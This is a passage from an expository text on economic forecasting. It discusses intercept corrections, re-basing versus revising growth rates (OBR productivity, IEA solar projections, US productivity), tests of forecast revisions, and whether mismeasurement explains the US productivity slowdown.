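| Correction | No shift | Shift of half a doubling |
|---|---|---|
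| None | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Half the latest error | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| The whole latest error | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Correcting for half of the last error brings most of the benefit of a full correction and adds little error. Tessier and Armstrong call this rule inexpensive and objective, though they report that such adjustments have improved economic forecasts only modestly. A forecaster can also correct by the average of the last k errors, which lowers the squared error to σ²(1 + 1/k), but only once k readings have arrived since the shift. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, each one causes a small lasting shift, so a full correction is right even in ordinary times.

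The danger is greatest when the latest reading is faulty. In the running example, a full correction lowers the forecast for month 36 from 800 to 566. If the instrument merely misread month 24, the forecast should have stayed at 800, and the correction creates an error of half a doubling.

In British forecasts from around the 2008–09 recession, intercept corrections prevented large, repeated errors in forecasts of output growth, which had shifted. They did not improve forecasts of unemployment, which standard models predicted well throughout.

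*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* measures how much corrections can worsen forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones. Its correctors are more elaborate than a simple intercept correction, but one of them, like an intercept correction, learns from recent errors. Where the grid operators' published forecast was most accurate, that corrector raised the average squared error by 85%, and another, fitted once to older data, raised it by 102%. The paper's remedy is to combine the uncorrected forecast with the corrected ones, weighting each by its past performance. The combination improved forecasts in all seven zones, with gains ranging from almost nothing to 57%.

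But when the combination was trained on provisional demand figures, it improved forecasts of the final figures in only four zones. The correction included an error from the data that no weighting of the forecasts could remove.

### The inflation forecasts of 2021

A correction based on the latest error can only begin after the first miss. American inflation in 2021 shows how large the errors from this delay can be. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) reports that consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93% that year. Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89%, although its members revised them during the year. The rise in inflation was a shift in its mean, which is a break in the slope of the price level.

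In December 2020, the latest forecast errors came from a period of low inflation and did not indicate that inflation would rise. Stevanović therefore used errors from an earlier period. He fitted a simple model of monthly inflation to data up to early 1978 and recorded how far it missed in each of the next 12 months. He then added those errors, month by month, to the same model's forecasts for 2021. The uncorrected model forecast inflation of about 3.5%, while the corrected forecasts averaged 6.83%.

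A match within 0.1 points is less impressive than it looks. The monthly figures for 2021 ranged from 2.9% to 11.5%, so the average could be close even if the monthly forecasts were not. More importantly, Stevanović chose 1978–79 as the precedent and published the result after the 2021 figures were known. Christiano's warning about choosing break dates after looking at the data also applies to choosing precedents.

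Stevanović answers that the signs were visible in December 2020. An index of supply chain pressure was four standard deviations above its average, oil prices were recovering fast, and monetary and fiscal policy were loose. He also says that the forecasts he modeled on the 1970s in May 2021 were far above any others available. By then inflation had already begun to rise, but much of the surge was still to come. A version of the method that weights past months by how closely oil prices resembled those of late 2020 also supports his result, and it doesn't require anyone to pick a period by hand.

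The correction does not explain the inflation, because the borrowed errors raise the forecast by the same amount whether supply or demand was the cause. Stevanović bases his analogy with the oil crises on supply disruptions, but he also cites work by Domenico Giannone and Giorgio Primiceri, who conclude that demand was the main cause of the surge after the pandemic.

### Does output return to its old trend?

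After a recession, a forecaster has to decide whether the economy will return to its old trend line or grow along a lower one. Two American economists argued publicly about this in March 2009. The Obama administration had forecast that output would shrink by 1.2% that year and then grow unusually fast, by more than 4% a year in 2012 and 2013. Its economists reasoned that rebounds follow recessions.

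Gregory Mankiw of Harvard objected on his blog that this assumed a return to trend. His earlier research with John Campbell had suggested that much of a fall in output is permanent, which economists test for as a unit root. Paul Krugman replied that it matters why output is low. A productivity slowdown may well last, but a recession leaves workers and factories idle. High unemployment tends to fall, and output grows faster than normal as people go back to work.

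Mankiw calculated that the administration's forecast implied output 15.6% higher in 2013 than in 2008, and offered Krugman a bet that it would not rise that much. Krugman did not take the bet, and output rose by only about 6%. But Krugman was right that unemployment would fall. It dropped from 10% in October 2009 to 5% by the end of 2015. Output still stayed well below its old trend because productivity and the labour force had grown more slowly than before.

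Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena had published evidence in 2008 that favoured Mankiw's forecast. They used data for 190 countries to estimate how a crisis changes growth in the year it strikes and in later years, then added up these effects to find the change in the level of output. Output can return to its old trend only if it grows faster than normal for a time after the crisis. They found almost no such growth after financial crises, and ten years later countries had regained less than one percentage point of the loss. The lasting losses ranged from about 4% to 16% across the kinds of crisis they studied, and output partly rebounded only after civil wars.

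These results concern severe crises, so they do not show that ordinary recessions leave permanent losses. They also depend on the assumption that growth would otherwise have continued as before. Cerra and Saxena found that forecasters tended to be too optimistic before financial crises. If a boom pushed output above a sustainable level, a trend line drawn through the boom starts too high, so some of the apparent loss is a level error.

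Economists call lasting damage from a temporary slump hysteresis. For example, workers who are unemployed for years may lose skills or stop looking for jobs, and output then follows a lower line parallel to its old trend. Laurence Ball introduced the term super-hysteresis for the worse case in which growth also remains slower, perhaps because firms have cut back on research. The table shows how far output would be below its old trend after a recession that lowers output by 6%, if normal growth is 2% a year.

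| Path after the recession | 2 years later | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to trend, with half the gap closing every two years | 3.0% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Hysteresis | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Super-hysteresis, with growth of 1.5% a year | 6.9% | 8.3% | 10.5% | 14.8% |

After two years, the gap under super-hysteresis is less than one percentage point larger than under hysteresis, a difference within the range of ordinary data revisions. A forecaster who applies an intercept correction and keeps the old growth rate forecasts the hysteresis path. That forecast will be too low if output returns to trend and increasingly too high if growth has slowed.

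In 2015, Olivier Blanchard, Eugenio Cerutti and Lawrence Summers examined 122 recessions in 23 countries. About two-thirds left output below the earlier trend, and in about half of those the gap kept widening. The economists cautioned that the recessions may not have caused these losses. An oil shock could cause both a recession and a lasting loss, or people may cut their spending because they already expect slower growth, in which case the slowdown causes the recession. They regarded recessions that central banks had caused deliberately to reduce inflation as the best evidence of hysteresis, or lasting damage from the recession itself, because these had no such common cause. Many of these recessions also left output lower.

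### What a successful correction can support

An intercept correction can improve a forecast even if the level was never the problem. In the running example, restarting from 283 at month 24 makes the forecast for month 48 exactly right if the level was wrong. If the quantity has instead doubled every 16 months all along, the correction reduces the month-48 error from one doubling to half a doubling. If the slope broke, it reduces the error from one and a half doublings to one.

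The correction removes half a doubling of error under each of these explanations, so its success doesn't favor any of them. It does suggest that the miss wasn't a passing fluctuation, because correcting for one would have made the next forecast worse. But the improved forecast doesn't show that the growth rate was right all along, since the forecast would have improved just as much if the rate had been wrong.

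Suppose a forecaster had restarted from 2009 output and assumed growth of 2.5% a year, roughly the rate before the crisis. The forecast for 2013 would have been about 8% above the 2008 level, much closer to the actual 6% than the administration's 15.6%. The remaining error is too small to show whether the crisis only lowered output once or also slowed growth, though it suggests slower growth.

A theory of why output fell makes predictions that the correction does not. For example, if long unemployment destroys skills, lasting output losses should be larger in countries where more people stayed out of work for years. Economists can check this without using the forecast.

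## Revising the growth rate too late or too soon

Re-basing can hide a wrong growth rate for years, because each restart removes the error that has built up since the last one. A long and well-documented example is the productivity forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has made the British government's official economic forecasts since 2010.

### British productivity since 2010

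Productivity, meaning output per hour worked, grew by 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, before the financial crisis, and much more slowly afterwards. The OBR repeatedly forecast that growth would soon return to its long-run trend, but it did not return, according to the economics blog Mainly Macro (2017).

The table compares the growth rate the OBR expected in the medium term, about five years ahead, with growth as statisticians measured it in late 2025. The figures come from the OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* and *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025).

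| Forecast | Medium-term growth expected | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2015 | About 2.2% a year | 0.6% a year, 2010–2019 |
| November 2017 | 1.2% | 0.4% a year, 2020–2024 |
| March 2025 | About 1¼% | −0.5% a year, mid-2023 to mid-2025 |
| November 2025 | 1.0% | Not yet known |

The last measured figure is the least reliable. It relies on a labour survey with known problems, and other data suggest growth in those two years was slightly positive. The earlier outcomes may also be too low. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) changed how it counts hours worked, which raised average growth for 2010–2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026).

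A forecaster who expects 2.2% a year and gets 0.6% will be about 8% too high after five years.

The OBR revised the slope in steps. It made one cut in March 2016 after a run of weak data, and the OBR's *Productivity* points out that productivity had disappointed in many other advanced economies too. It made a larger cut, of half a percentage point, in November 2017, but only for the next few years. In its 2018 long-term projections, the OBR still assumed that growth would return to the old rate of 2.0% a year from 2030–31 onwards.

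In March 2025 the OBR had to interpret another batch of weak data. It set out three possibilities for trend productivity, its estimate of productivity without the ups and downs of the business cycle.

| Scenario | Average growth, 2025–2029 | Level in 2029, compared with the central forecast | Interpretation of the weak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside | 1.2% a year | 1.3% higher | Temporary weakness or faulty measurement: productivity regains both its old level and its old growth rate |
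| Central | 0.9% | – | Productivity stays on a lower level but regains its old growth rate |
| Downside | 0.3% | 3.2% lower | Lasting weakness: the level and the growth rate are both lower |

The central forecast re-based the trend. It put the 2029 level 1.3% below the October 2024 forecast, but still had growth returning to about 1¼%. That looks like a sensible middle course, as the OBR's earlier forecasts did, but a forecaster can stay in the middle of the plausible range every year and still miss in the same direction each time. Long and Variable's *The budget, the OBR, and futurology* recalls that, early in the crisis, expecting only the old growth rate to return seemed rather pessimistic, because the economy might also have regained its old level.

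### A forecast that follows recent growth

In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) compared the OBR's record with a much simpler method, the smooth random walk, which estimates average growth over the previous two years and projects it forward. A growth rate from before a break therefore drops out of the forecast within two years. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the method only the data available when the OBR made each forecast. They measured accuracy by the square root of the average squared error.

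| Period | Result |
|---|---|
| 2010 to early 2020 | The smooth random walk was much more accurate beyond about 5 quarters |
| 2010 to late 2025 | The two were similar up to about 10 quarters, then the OBR fell further and further behind |
| Late 2022 to late 2025, on the OBR's newer measure of productivity | A similar pattern |

The second result is the strongest evidence because the researchers had settled on their method before adding several years of data. The first largely repeats a study that the same three researchers published in 2022, and the third covers only 13 quarters, too few to test a five-year forecast.

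Their diagnosis is that the OBR's model pulls every forecast back towards an old average. They illustrate it with the simple model that explained the damage from shifts in the mean. If average growth is μ and a fraction ρ of any deviation survives each year, then

forecast growth h years ahead = μ + ρʰ × (current growth − μ)

As h increases, ρʰ shrinks and the forecast approaches μ, whatever growth is now. Suppose μ is 2.1%, true average growth has fallen to 0.6%, and ρ is 0.5. Starting from current growth of 0.6%, the model forecasts 1.35% for next year, 1.73% for the year after and 2.05% for the fifth year. The forecast level of productivity is 0.8% too high after one year and 6% too high after five. That would explain why the OBR's forecasts were reasonably accurate at short horizons but poor at long ones.

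Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) add in *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors* that a break can alter many equations in a large model at once, and that finding out which ones may take years. They therefore advise the OBR to run the simple method alongside its own model, and to investigate wherever the model's built-in pull towards the old average makes the forecasts worse.

An important weakness of the comparison is that its many quarters all share one history. British productivity growth fell once, around 2008, and stayed low, which is ideal for a method that projects recent growth. If growth had recovered, the OBR's forecasts in the example above would have been right and the simple one would have been about 6% too low. The comparison also uses older figures for hours worked, and the ONS's new ones make the OBR's forecasts look less over-optimistic in some years.

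### Reasons for moving slowly

The OBR defends its caution mainly on historical grounds. In its 2025 outlook, the OBR observes that growth changes from one era to another, but that sudden rises and falls within an era usually reverse in part. A new era is easier to identify in hindsight than while it is under way. After the pandemic, early data also seemed to show growth rising towards the OBR's assumption, and the apparent rise disappeared only when the data were later revised.

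*Navigating in the fog*, a 2025 paper from the think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research, argued that it was too soon to cut the forecast rate of productivity growth. It noted that the ONS typically revised its estimates of annual productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points, up or down, within three years, and that a cut would lead the government to raise taxes or reduce spending based on uncertain data. The size of the revisions is a reason to doubt the data, but the effect on taxes and spending gives no information about how fast productivity will grow. A forecaster who delays a revision because of that effect is not publishing a best estimate.

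A rough calculation shows how much delay is justified by noise in the data. Suppose growth varies independently from year to year around its average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average of k years then has a standard error of 1/√k points. For a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 2.1% to 0.6%, the difference of 1.5 points must be 3.3 standard errors, which takes about five years of data. If data revisions add an independent error of 0.6 points to each year's figure, it takes nearly seven. Counting from 2010, a careful forecaster would have cut the growth rate between about 2015 and 2017. The OBR made its cuts in 2016 and 2017, so its timing is easier to defend than it looks on a chart of its misses.

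The size of the cuts is harder to defend, at least on the data the OBR had. Until November 2025 it assumed that growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, would return to a rate halfway between its averages before and after the crisis. For output per hour, the midpoint of those averages, 2.1% and 0.6%, is 1.35%, close to the 1.3% in its forecast. The midpoint was a reasonable guess when no one knew which period the future would resemble. But the assumption gave the pre-crisis period the same weight in 2024 as it would have had in 2012, despite twelve more years of evidence against a recovery.

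In November 2025 the OBR lowered its forecast of medium-term growth from 1.3% to 1.0%. On the same scale from 0.6% to 2.1%, the new forecast gives the years before the crisis a weight of a little over a quarter. The OBR reasoned that a strong rebound had become less likely so long after the pandemic and the energy crisis. It also cited causes that should last, such as weaker trade and the decline of highly productive industries. It still expected growth to pick up as past shocks faded, with artificial intelligence adding 0.2 percentage points by 2030.

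The cut did not follow sudden bad news. A month earlier, Christensen and Thwaites (2025) noted in *Trend setters* that the latest productivity growth data were, if anything, slightly encouraging. This does not count against the timing, because a slope estimate should depend on the whole record, and the latest quarter adds very little to it.

The same forecast corrected the level of output in the opposite direction. Revised data and a strong start to the year left 2025 output 1.1% higher than the OBR had expected in March. The OBR also lowered growth for 2026 to 2029 by 0.3 percentage points a year, which reduces output by about 1.2% by 2029. The two changes nearly cancel, so the forecast for output in 2029 hardly moved. Comparing only the 2029 figures would hide the OBR's largest change to the growth rate in eight years.

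Meanwhile, the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that oversees economic policy, opened an inquiry into the OBR's record in December 2025, and two of the OBR's leaders gave evidence the following May. In *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), the committee rejected fundamental reform and asked for an additional ten-year forecast. The slope would matter more in such a forecast, because an error of 0.3 percentage points a year in the growth rate puts the level about 1.5% off after five years and 3% off after ten.

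In explaining its errors, the OBR puts more weight on shocks than Castle and colleagues do. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes much of the error in its forecasts for 2024–25 to the pandemic and the energy crisis of 2022, and adds that a central forecast assumes no shocks. This assumption biases the forecast only if good and bad shocks differ in size, and the OBR wrote in October 2026 that unexpected shocks tend to be larger on the downside. If so, a forecast that leaves them out will be too high on average, even if its growth rate is right for a year without shocks. People who plan with the forecast also need to allow for shocks.

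In its October 2026 outlook, the OBR also re-based upwards. Recent growth had been stronger than expected, and the OBR judged that the gain would last, so it raised the starting level of the economy's potential output. It kept its forecast for growth in total factor productivity at 0.8% in 2030. The ONS's new figures came too late for this forecast, and the OBR will consider in its next one whether to make a change in response.

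### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has underestimated solar power for even longer than the OBR overestimated productivity. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* starts from the latest figure for installed solar capacity. For many years, its central scenarios projected that annual additions would stay roughly at their latest level or fall below it.

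| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 gigawatts installed by 2024 | The world reached this in early 2015 |
| 2012 | Just over 600 gigawatts installed by 2035 | The world reached this around 2020 |
| 2023 | 500 gigawatts added in 2030 | The world added more than this in 2024 |
| 2025, Current Policies Scenario | About 540 gigawatts added per year until 2035 | Too early to tell |

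The 2012 projection started from 67 gigawatts in 2011, so it implied average additions of about 22 gigawatts a year. The world had added about 30 gigawatts in 2011.

The agency kept correcting the level of yearly additions but left their projected growth close to zero. Suppose additions grow by 25% a year while each edition holds them constant. Five years after any edition, actual yearly additions are three times the projected ones, and the total added since then is about twice the projection. The next edition starts from the correct level, but five years later it is wrong by the same factors.

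The IEA replies that these projections show where governments' stated policies would lead and are not forecasts. In 2019 it renamed its main scenario the Stated Policies Scenario to make this clearer. This defence is legitimate, and in principle an analyst could test it much as Hausfather and colleagues tested climate projections, by putting the policies that governments actually adopted into the IEA's model and checking whether it then gives the right amount of solar power.

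New policies are unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. Panels became cheaper faster than most energy models assumed, and cheaper panels sell better under any policy. The reply also doesn't help investors or grid planners who use the scenario as a forecast. If governments regularly add support for solar power, a scenario that excludes future support will regularly be too low, and readers can correct for that. But it may not always be too low, since crowded grids or a change of policy in China could hold additions near their present level, which would make the flat projection right.

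### American productivity and the opposite mistake

A forecaster determined to avoid this mistake may revise the growth rate after every change in recent data. This is risky because growth can return to its earlier rate, as American productivity growth did. Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, nearly 3% for the next ten years, and about 1.5% again from 2005 until the pandemic.

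Forecasters raised their estimates of long-run growth in the late 1990s, several years after growth began to accelerate. Many attributed the acceleration to computers and the internet and expected it to last. When growth slowed in the mid-2000s, they had only recently got used to the higher rate, and they spent the following years lowering their estimates again.

The forecasters may have been using the data well. In 2007 Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams showed that a Kalman filter, using only the data available at each date, closely reproduced economists' forecasts of long-run productivity growth. The forecasters had revised about as fast as the noise in the data justified, but the fast growth ended soon after they had become confident in it.

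In a 2017 paper on forecasts and outcomes for American total factor productivity, Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills found that recent growth had been a poor guide to growth over the following decade. Forecasts that relied on it missed the acceleration of the mid-1990s and then the slowdown ten years later. Crafts and Mills concluded that the weak growth of the 2010s did not prove that growth would stay weak.

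Suppose a forecaster in 1995 had projected the average growth rate of the previous ten years, about 1.5%. Actual growth was about 3%, so the forecast for 2005 would have been some 14% too low. In 2005, the same rule would have given a rate of 3% and a forecast for 2015 that was about 16% too high. Using the average since the Second World War instead, a little over 2%, would have roughly halved both errors.

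In Britain after 2008, the most recent growth rate would have been the best one to extrapolate, and the long-run average the worst. Economists can now explain the difference, but forecasters in 2005 and 2012 had little evidence of which kind of case they were in.

### How many years to average

The choice between these two mistakes depends on how noisy growth is and how often it breaks. Suppose yearly growth varies independently around its average with standard deviation σ, and the average changed by d at some point in the past. A forecaster takes the mean of the last m years, of which a share s came before the break. The estimate of current average growth then has

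average squared error = (s × d)² + σ²/m

The first term comes from using old data and the second from using little data. The table gives the typical error (the square root) for σ = 1 percentage point and d = 1.5 points, about the size of the British and American breaks.

| Years averaged | No break | Break 2 years ago | Break 5 years ago | Break 10 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
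| 5 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.24 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 0.78 |

A two-year average is the best of these only shortly after a break. If nothing has changed, its typical error is three times that of a 20-year average. Over a five-year forecast, an error of 0.71 percentage points a year puts the level about 3.6% off. Castle and colleagues' method was still more accurate in Britain despite this drawback, because the old average was so inaccurate.

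A five-year average is a fair compromise in this example, since its error is never more than about twice the lowest in its column. With smaller breaks or noisier data, longer averages do better. This fits Farmer and Lafond's experiment with technology costs, in which forecasts kept improving as the record grew to 16 yearly changes. None of these averages protects against a break that comes after the forecast, which was the main problem in America in 1995 and 2005.

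### Revisions that follow from earlier revisions

A forecaster's revisions can show which mistake is more common. In 1987, William Nordhaus proposed a test that uses successive forecasts of the same event, such as output in 2030. An efficient forecast already includes everything the forecaster knows, so only news can change it, and news is unpredictable. The next revision should therefore be as likely to go up as down, whatever the last one was. If one cut is usually followed by another, the forecaster could have made a larger cut the first time.

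The table shows this for two forecasters who expect the quantity in the running example to double every 12 months and forecast its value in month 72. In the first case, the true doubling time is 16 months, and the forecaster re-bases every two years without changing the slope. In the second, the true doubling time is 12 months, but a temporary fluctuation lowers the reading at month 24 to 283. This forecaster restarts from each new reading and assumes that growth will continue at the rate of the last two years.

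| Date | Re-basing: forecast for month 72 | Revision, in doublings | Chasing: forecast for month 72 | Revision, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 6,400 | – | 6,400 | – |
| Month 24 | 4,525 | −0.5 | 2,263 | −1.5 |
| Month 48 | 3,200 | −0.5 | 9,051 | +2.0 |
| Month 72 (actual value) | 2,263 | −0.5 | 6,400 | −0.5 |

The first forecaster's revisions all have the same sign, while the second's alternate. Positive correlation between successive revisions suggests that a forecaster reacts too slowly, and negative correlation suggests overreaction. Nordhaus found mostly positive correlation in the forecasts he examined, and suggested that forecasters tend to adjust too gradually after surprises.

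Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko turned the idea into a measure of how slowly forecasts adjust. In a 2015 paper they estimated

outcome − forecast = c + β × (latest revision of that forecast) + noise

If forecasts are efficient, β is zero. If they move only a fraction G of the way towards what the new information implies, then β = (1 − G)/G. The estimated β for American professional forecasters' average predictions of inflation is about 1.2, which makes G about 0.45. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation came in, on average, 1.2 points above the revised forecast.

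The average forecast can move too slowly without any forecaster being stubborn, because each may see a different, noisy piece of the evidence and be right to react cautiously. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on individual forecasters in 2020 and found that most of them overreacted to news, so a consensus can be slow even when its members revise too much. To judge a single institution, one should test its own revisions.

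Limited evidence suggests that the OBR adjusts its growth rate slowly. The OBR counts six forecasts, including the one in November 2025, in which it lowered five-year productivity growth by a similar amount or more. That count leaves out upward revisions, and the medium term moves forward with every forecast, so successive growth rates don't cover the same years. A proper test would follow the forecasts for one fixed year.

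One real break can also lead an efficient forecaster to make several revisions in the same direction. After growth falls, each new year of weak data is further evidence of the fall, and the forecaster lowers the estimate a little each time. The forecaster could not have known in advance that the data would be weak, so the revisions look predictable only to someone who already knows that growth had fallen for good. The test is sound when it covers many breaks, including some apparent ones that proved temporary, but British productivity since 2010 includes only one.

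### What a run of misses shows

The same difficulty affects the simplest argument for changing the slope, that the forecasts always miss on the same side. If the slope is right and the misses are independent, the chance that every forecast is too high halves with each additional miss, from 1 in 8 for three misses to about 1 in 1,000 for ten. A forecaster who would have found ten low forecasts just as convincing should double that last chance, to about 1 in 500.

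Suppose instead that the forecaster overestimates growth, so that each forecast has an 80% chance of being too high. Three high forecasts in a row are (0.8/0.5)³, or about four, times as likely as they would be with the right slope, and five in a row are about ten times as likely. A forecaster who initially thought there was a 20% chance of this overestimate should raise that to 51% after three misses and 72% after five.

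These figures all depend on independence, and published forecasts rarely have it. Two five-year forecasts made a year apart share four years of shocks. If the slope is right and the shocks are independent, normally distributed and permanent, the errors of the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8. The chance that they have the same sign is then

1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 0.80

instead of 0.5. For forecasts made six months apart, as the OBR's usually are, the correlation is 0.9 and the chance is 86%. If each miss has an 80% chance of falling on the same side as the one before, five in a row occur 41% of the time (0.8⁴) even with the right slope. With independent misses, the figure is 6%.

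The OBR published about 30 forecasts between 2010 and 2025. If the forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all of them being too high would be about one in a billion. But those years contain only three separate five-year periods, and the chance of three high misses is 1 in 8.

The size of the misses is more informative. With yearly shocks of one percentage point and a growth rate estimated from ten years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.7% for the error of a five-year forecast. If a forecaster expects growth of 2.2% a year and gets 0.6%, a single five-year forecast misses by 8%, or three standard deviations. If the true figure was 1.0%, the ONS's new average for 2010–2024, the error is 6%, or a little over two standard deviations.

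## Changing the metric

A forecaster can also keep both the level and the slope and attribute the miss to the measurement, arguing that the quantity grew as forecast but the metric did not capture the growth.

A forecaster who changes the metric may be measuring the same quantity better or measuring a different one, and only a better measurement of the same quantity can show that the original forecast was right. Statisticians who replace a poor survey of working hours with tax records are still measuring hours, so if the better figures match the forecast, the forecast was right. A forecaster who switches from counting the transistors on a chip to timing its calculations is measuring something else, so the chip's speed can't correct a wrong forecast of transistor counts.

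Some changes are harder to classify. Statisticians measure growth in output by dividing spending by a price index. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but works twice as fast, a price index that isn't adjusted for the improvement understates output. Correcting the index measures the same quantity better, because official statistics already aim to adjust prices for quality. Adding the enjoyment people get from free videos changes what is being measured, because national accounts cover market production, which doesn't include that enjoyment.

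### Why a constant bias explains no miss

As the formula for the parts of an error showed, a bias in the metric causes a miss only if it changes. In terms of growth rates, with m₀ and mₕ again the logarithms of the bias at the start and at horizon h,

measured growth = true growth + (mₕ − m₀)/h

The table applies this to a quantity that really does double every 12 months, as the forecaster in the running example expected.

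| Instrument | Month 0 | Month 24 | Month 48 | Measured doublings, first and second two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 2, 2 |
| Always 29% low | 71 | 283 | 1,131 | 2, 2 |
| Loses half a doubling every two years | 100 | 283 | 800 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Accurate until month 24, then loses half a doubling every two years | 100 | 400 | 1,131 | 2, 1.5 |

If an instrument always reads 29% low, the forecaster starts from 71 and correctly forecasts a reading of 283 for month 24. The forecast is also correct if the instrument has always under-read by a growing percentage, provided the forecaster estimated the growth rate from its past readings. Those readings double every 16 months, so the forecast is again 283. Measured growth slows only in the last row, where the instrument starts to under-read by a growing percentage partway through.

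Someone who blames mismeasurement for a slowdown therefore has to show that the figures understate growth by more than they used to. Showing that the figures are too low, or that they understate growth, is not enough. The economist James Stock made this point in a poll by the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago, writing that the explanation "requires a worsening rate of mismeasurement".

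The explanation also requires a larger measurement error the longer slow growth continues. If growth stays slow for 20 years and the instrument in the last row is the only cause, the instrument must by then show only 1/32 of the true value.

### Did American productivity really slow down?

American growth slowed from 3.26% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.44% in 2004–2014, just as smartphones, search engines and social networks were spreading. Several economists suspected that the statistics didn't capture much of the value of these technologies.

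Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, first worked out how much output would have to be missing from the statistics to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at the earlier rate, with the same hours worked, American businesses would have produced about $3 trillion (24%) more in 2015. They then looked for errors in the statistics and corrected the figures for both periods, before and after the slowdown.

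Computers seemed to support the mismeasurement explanation, because the bias in their official price index grew after 2004. In the period before 2004, the official index for computers and related equipment fell by 19.3% a year, while an index based on outside research fell by 27.3%. In the later period, the figures were 6.6% and 18.6%. The official index therefore understated the annual price decline by 8 percentage points in the first period and 12 in the second.

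But the effect of the price error on measured output shrank, because the United States had stopped making most of its computers. When an American firm buys an imported computer, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it as an import, so an error in its price largely cancels. Domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. An 8-point error on 2.9% of output understates growth by roughly 0.23 points a year, while a 12-point error on 0.5% understates it by roughly 0.06.

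Byrne and colleagues did the full calculation in stages. Each row of the table includes the corrections in the rows above it.

| Corrections included | Added to yearly growth, 1995–2004 | Added, 2004–2014 | Change in the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and communications equipment | 0.27 points | 0.13 points | 0.14 larger |
| Specialised equipment and software | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 larger |
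| Intangible investment, such as training and branding | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.31 larger |
| Internet access, online shopping, imports and fracking | About 0.39 | About 0.28 | About 0.1 larger |

The corrections in the last row reduce the slowdown by about 0.2 points. For example, firms that moved production to China in the early 2000s paid less for the same goods, but the import statistics largely missed the saving. This made imports look too small and American output growth look about 0.1 points too fast before 2004. The earlier corrections outweigh this effect.

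Software is a weak spot in the analysis because good price data for it are scarce, and it made up almost half of information technology investment after 2004. Byrne and colleagues therefore assumed, in favour of the mismeasurement explanation, that software prices fell 5% a year faster than measured, but only after 2004. This added just 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth. They also found that productivity slowed in industries with relatively good measurement, such as manufacturing and wholesale trade.

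Robert Gordon added a historical argument in a published comment on the paper. Growth in total factor productivity averaged 2.1% a year until 1973, 0.5% until 1995, 2.0% until 2004 and 0.5% after that. If mismeasurement explained all of these changes, the understatement of annual growth must have increased by about 1.5 points in 1973, fallen back in 1995 and increased again in 2004, although statisticians used much the same methods throughout. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a bias can change while the methods stay the same, as it did with the move to imported computers.

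### Looking for the missing trillions

Chad Syverson approached the question from the other side and asked whether the new technologies could plausibly be worth as much as the missing output. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, started from quarterly growth in output per hour, which averaged 0.711% from 1995 to 2004 and 0.330% afterwards. The difference is 0.381 points a quarter. Over the 43 quarters to the third quarter of 2015 it compounds to

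1.00381⁴³ − 1 = 17.8%

Applied to all of GDP, this comes to $3.2 trillion a year. But the productivity series leaves out government, farms and households, which make up about a quarter of the economy. If productivity in those sectors did not slow at all, the missing output is only $2.4 trillion. Syverson settled on $2.7 trillion, using a measure that covers the whole economy. When he published the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2017), he put the figure at $3 trillion, or $9,300 per American. The tests below use the 2016 figures.

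The first test compares countries. If productivity statistics miss growth from digital products, measured productivity should have slowed most where people use or make the most of them. Productivity growth fell in 29 of 30 mostly rich countries, but the size of the fall had no clear relation to broadband access or to the digital industries' share of the economy. With data for about 25 countries, the test can rule out only a fairly strong relation. Given Syverson's standard error, a country with 20 percentage points more broadband access could still have had a slowdown about a third of a point larger or smaller, compared with an average slowdown of 1.2 points.

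Syverson then collected estimates of what the internet is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Most came to between $17 billion and $132 billion a year in 2015. A method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow gives a much higher figure because it counts the time people spend online. Syverson valued all 10.8 hours of an average person's daily free time at the average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour. Together with income, that makes about $128,400 a year. Goolsbee and Klenow's highest estimate puts the internet's value at 3% of this total, or $3,850 per person. Counting only people with broadband, and subtracting the equivalent figure for 2004, leaves $842 billion. Even with these generous assumptions, the internet accounts for less than a third of the missing output.

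The digital industries are also too small to account for $2.7 trillion in unmeasured output. Their measured output grew by about $545 billion after inflation between 2004 and 2015. With the additional $2.7 trillion, it would have grown by six times that amount, and their output per worker would have risen by 363% in 11 years. Output per worker rose by 83% in durable manufacturing, the fastest-growing major sector of the 1995–2004 boom.

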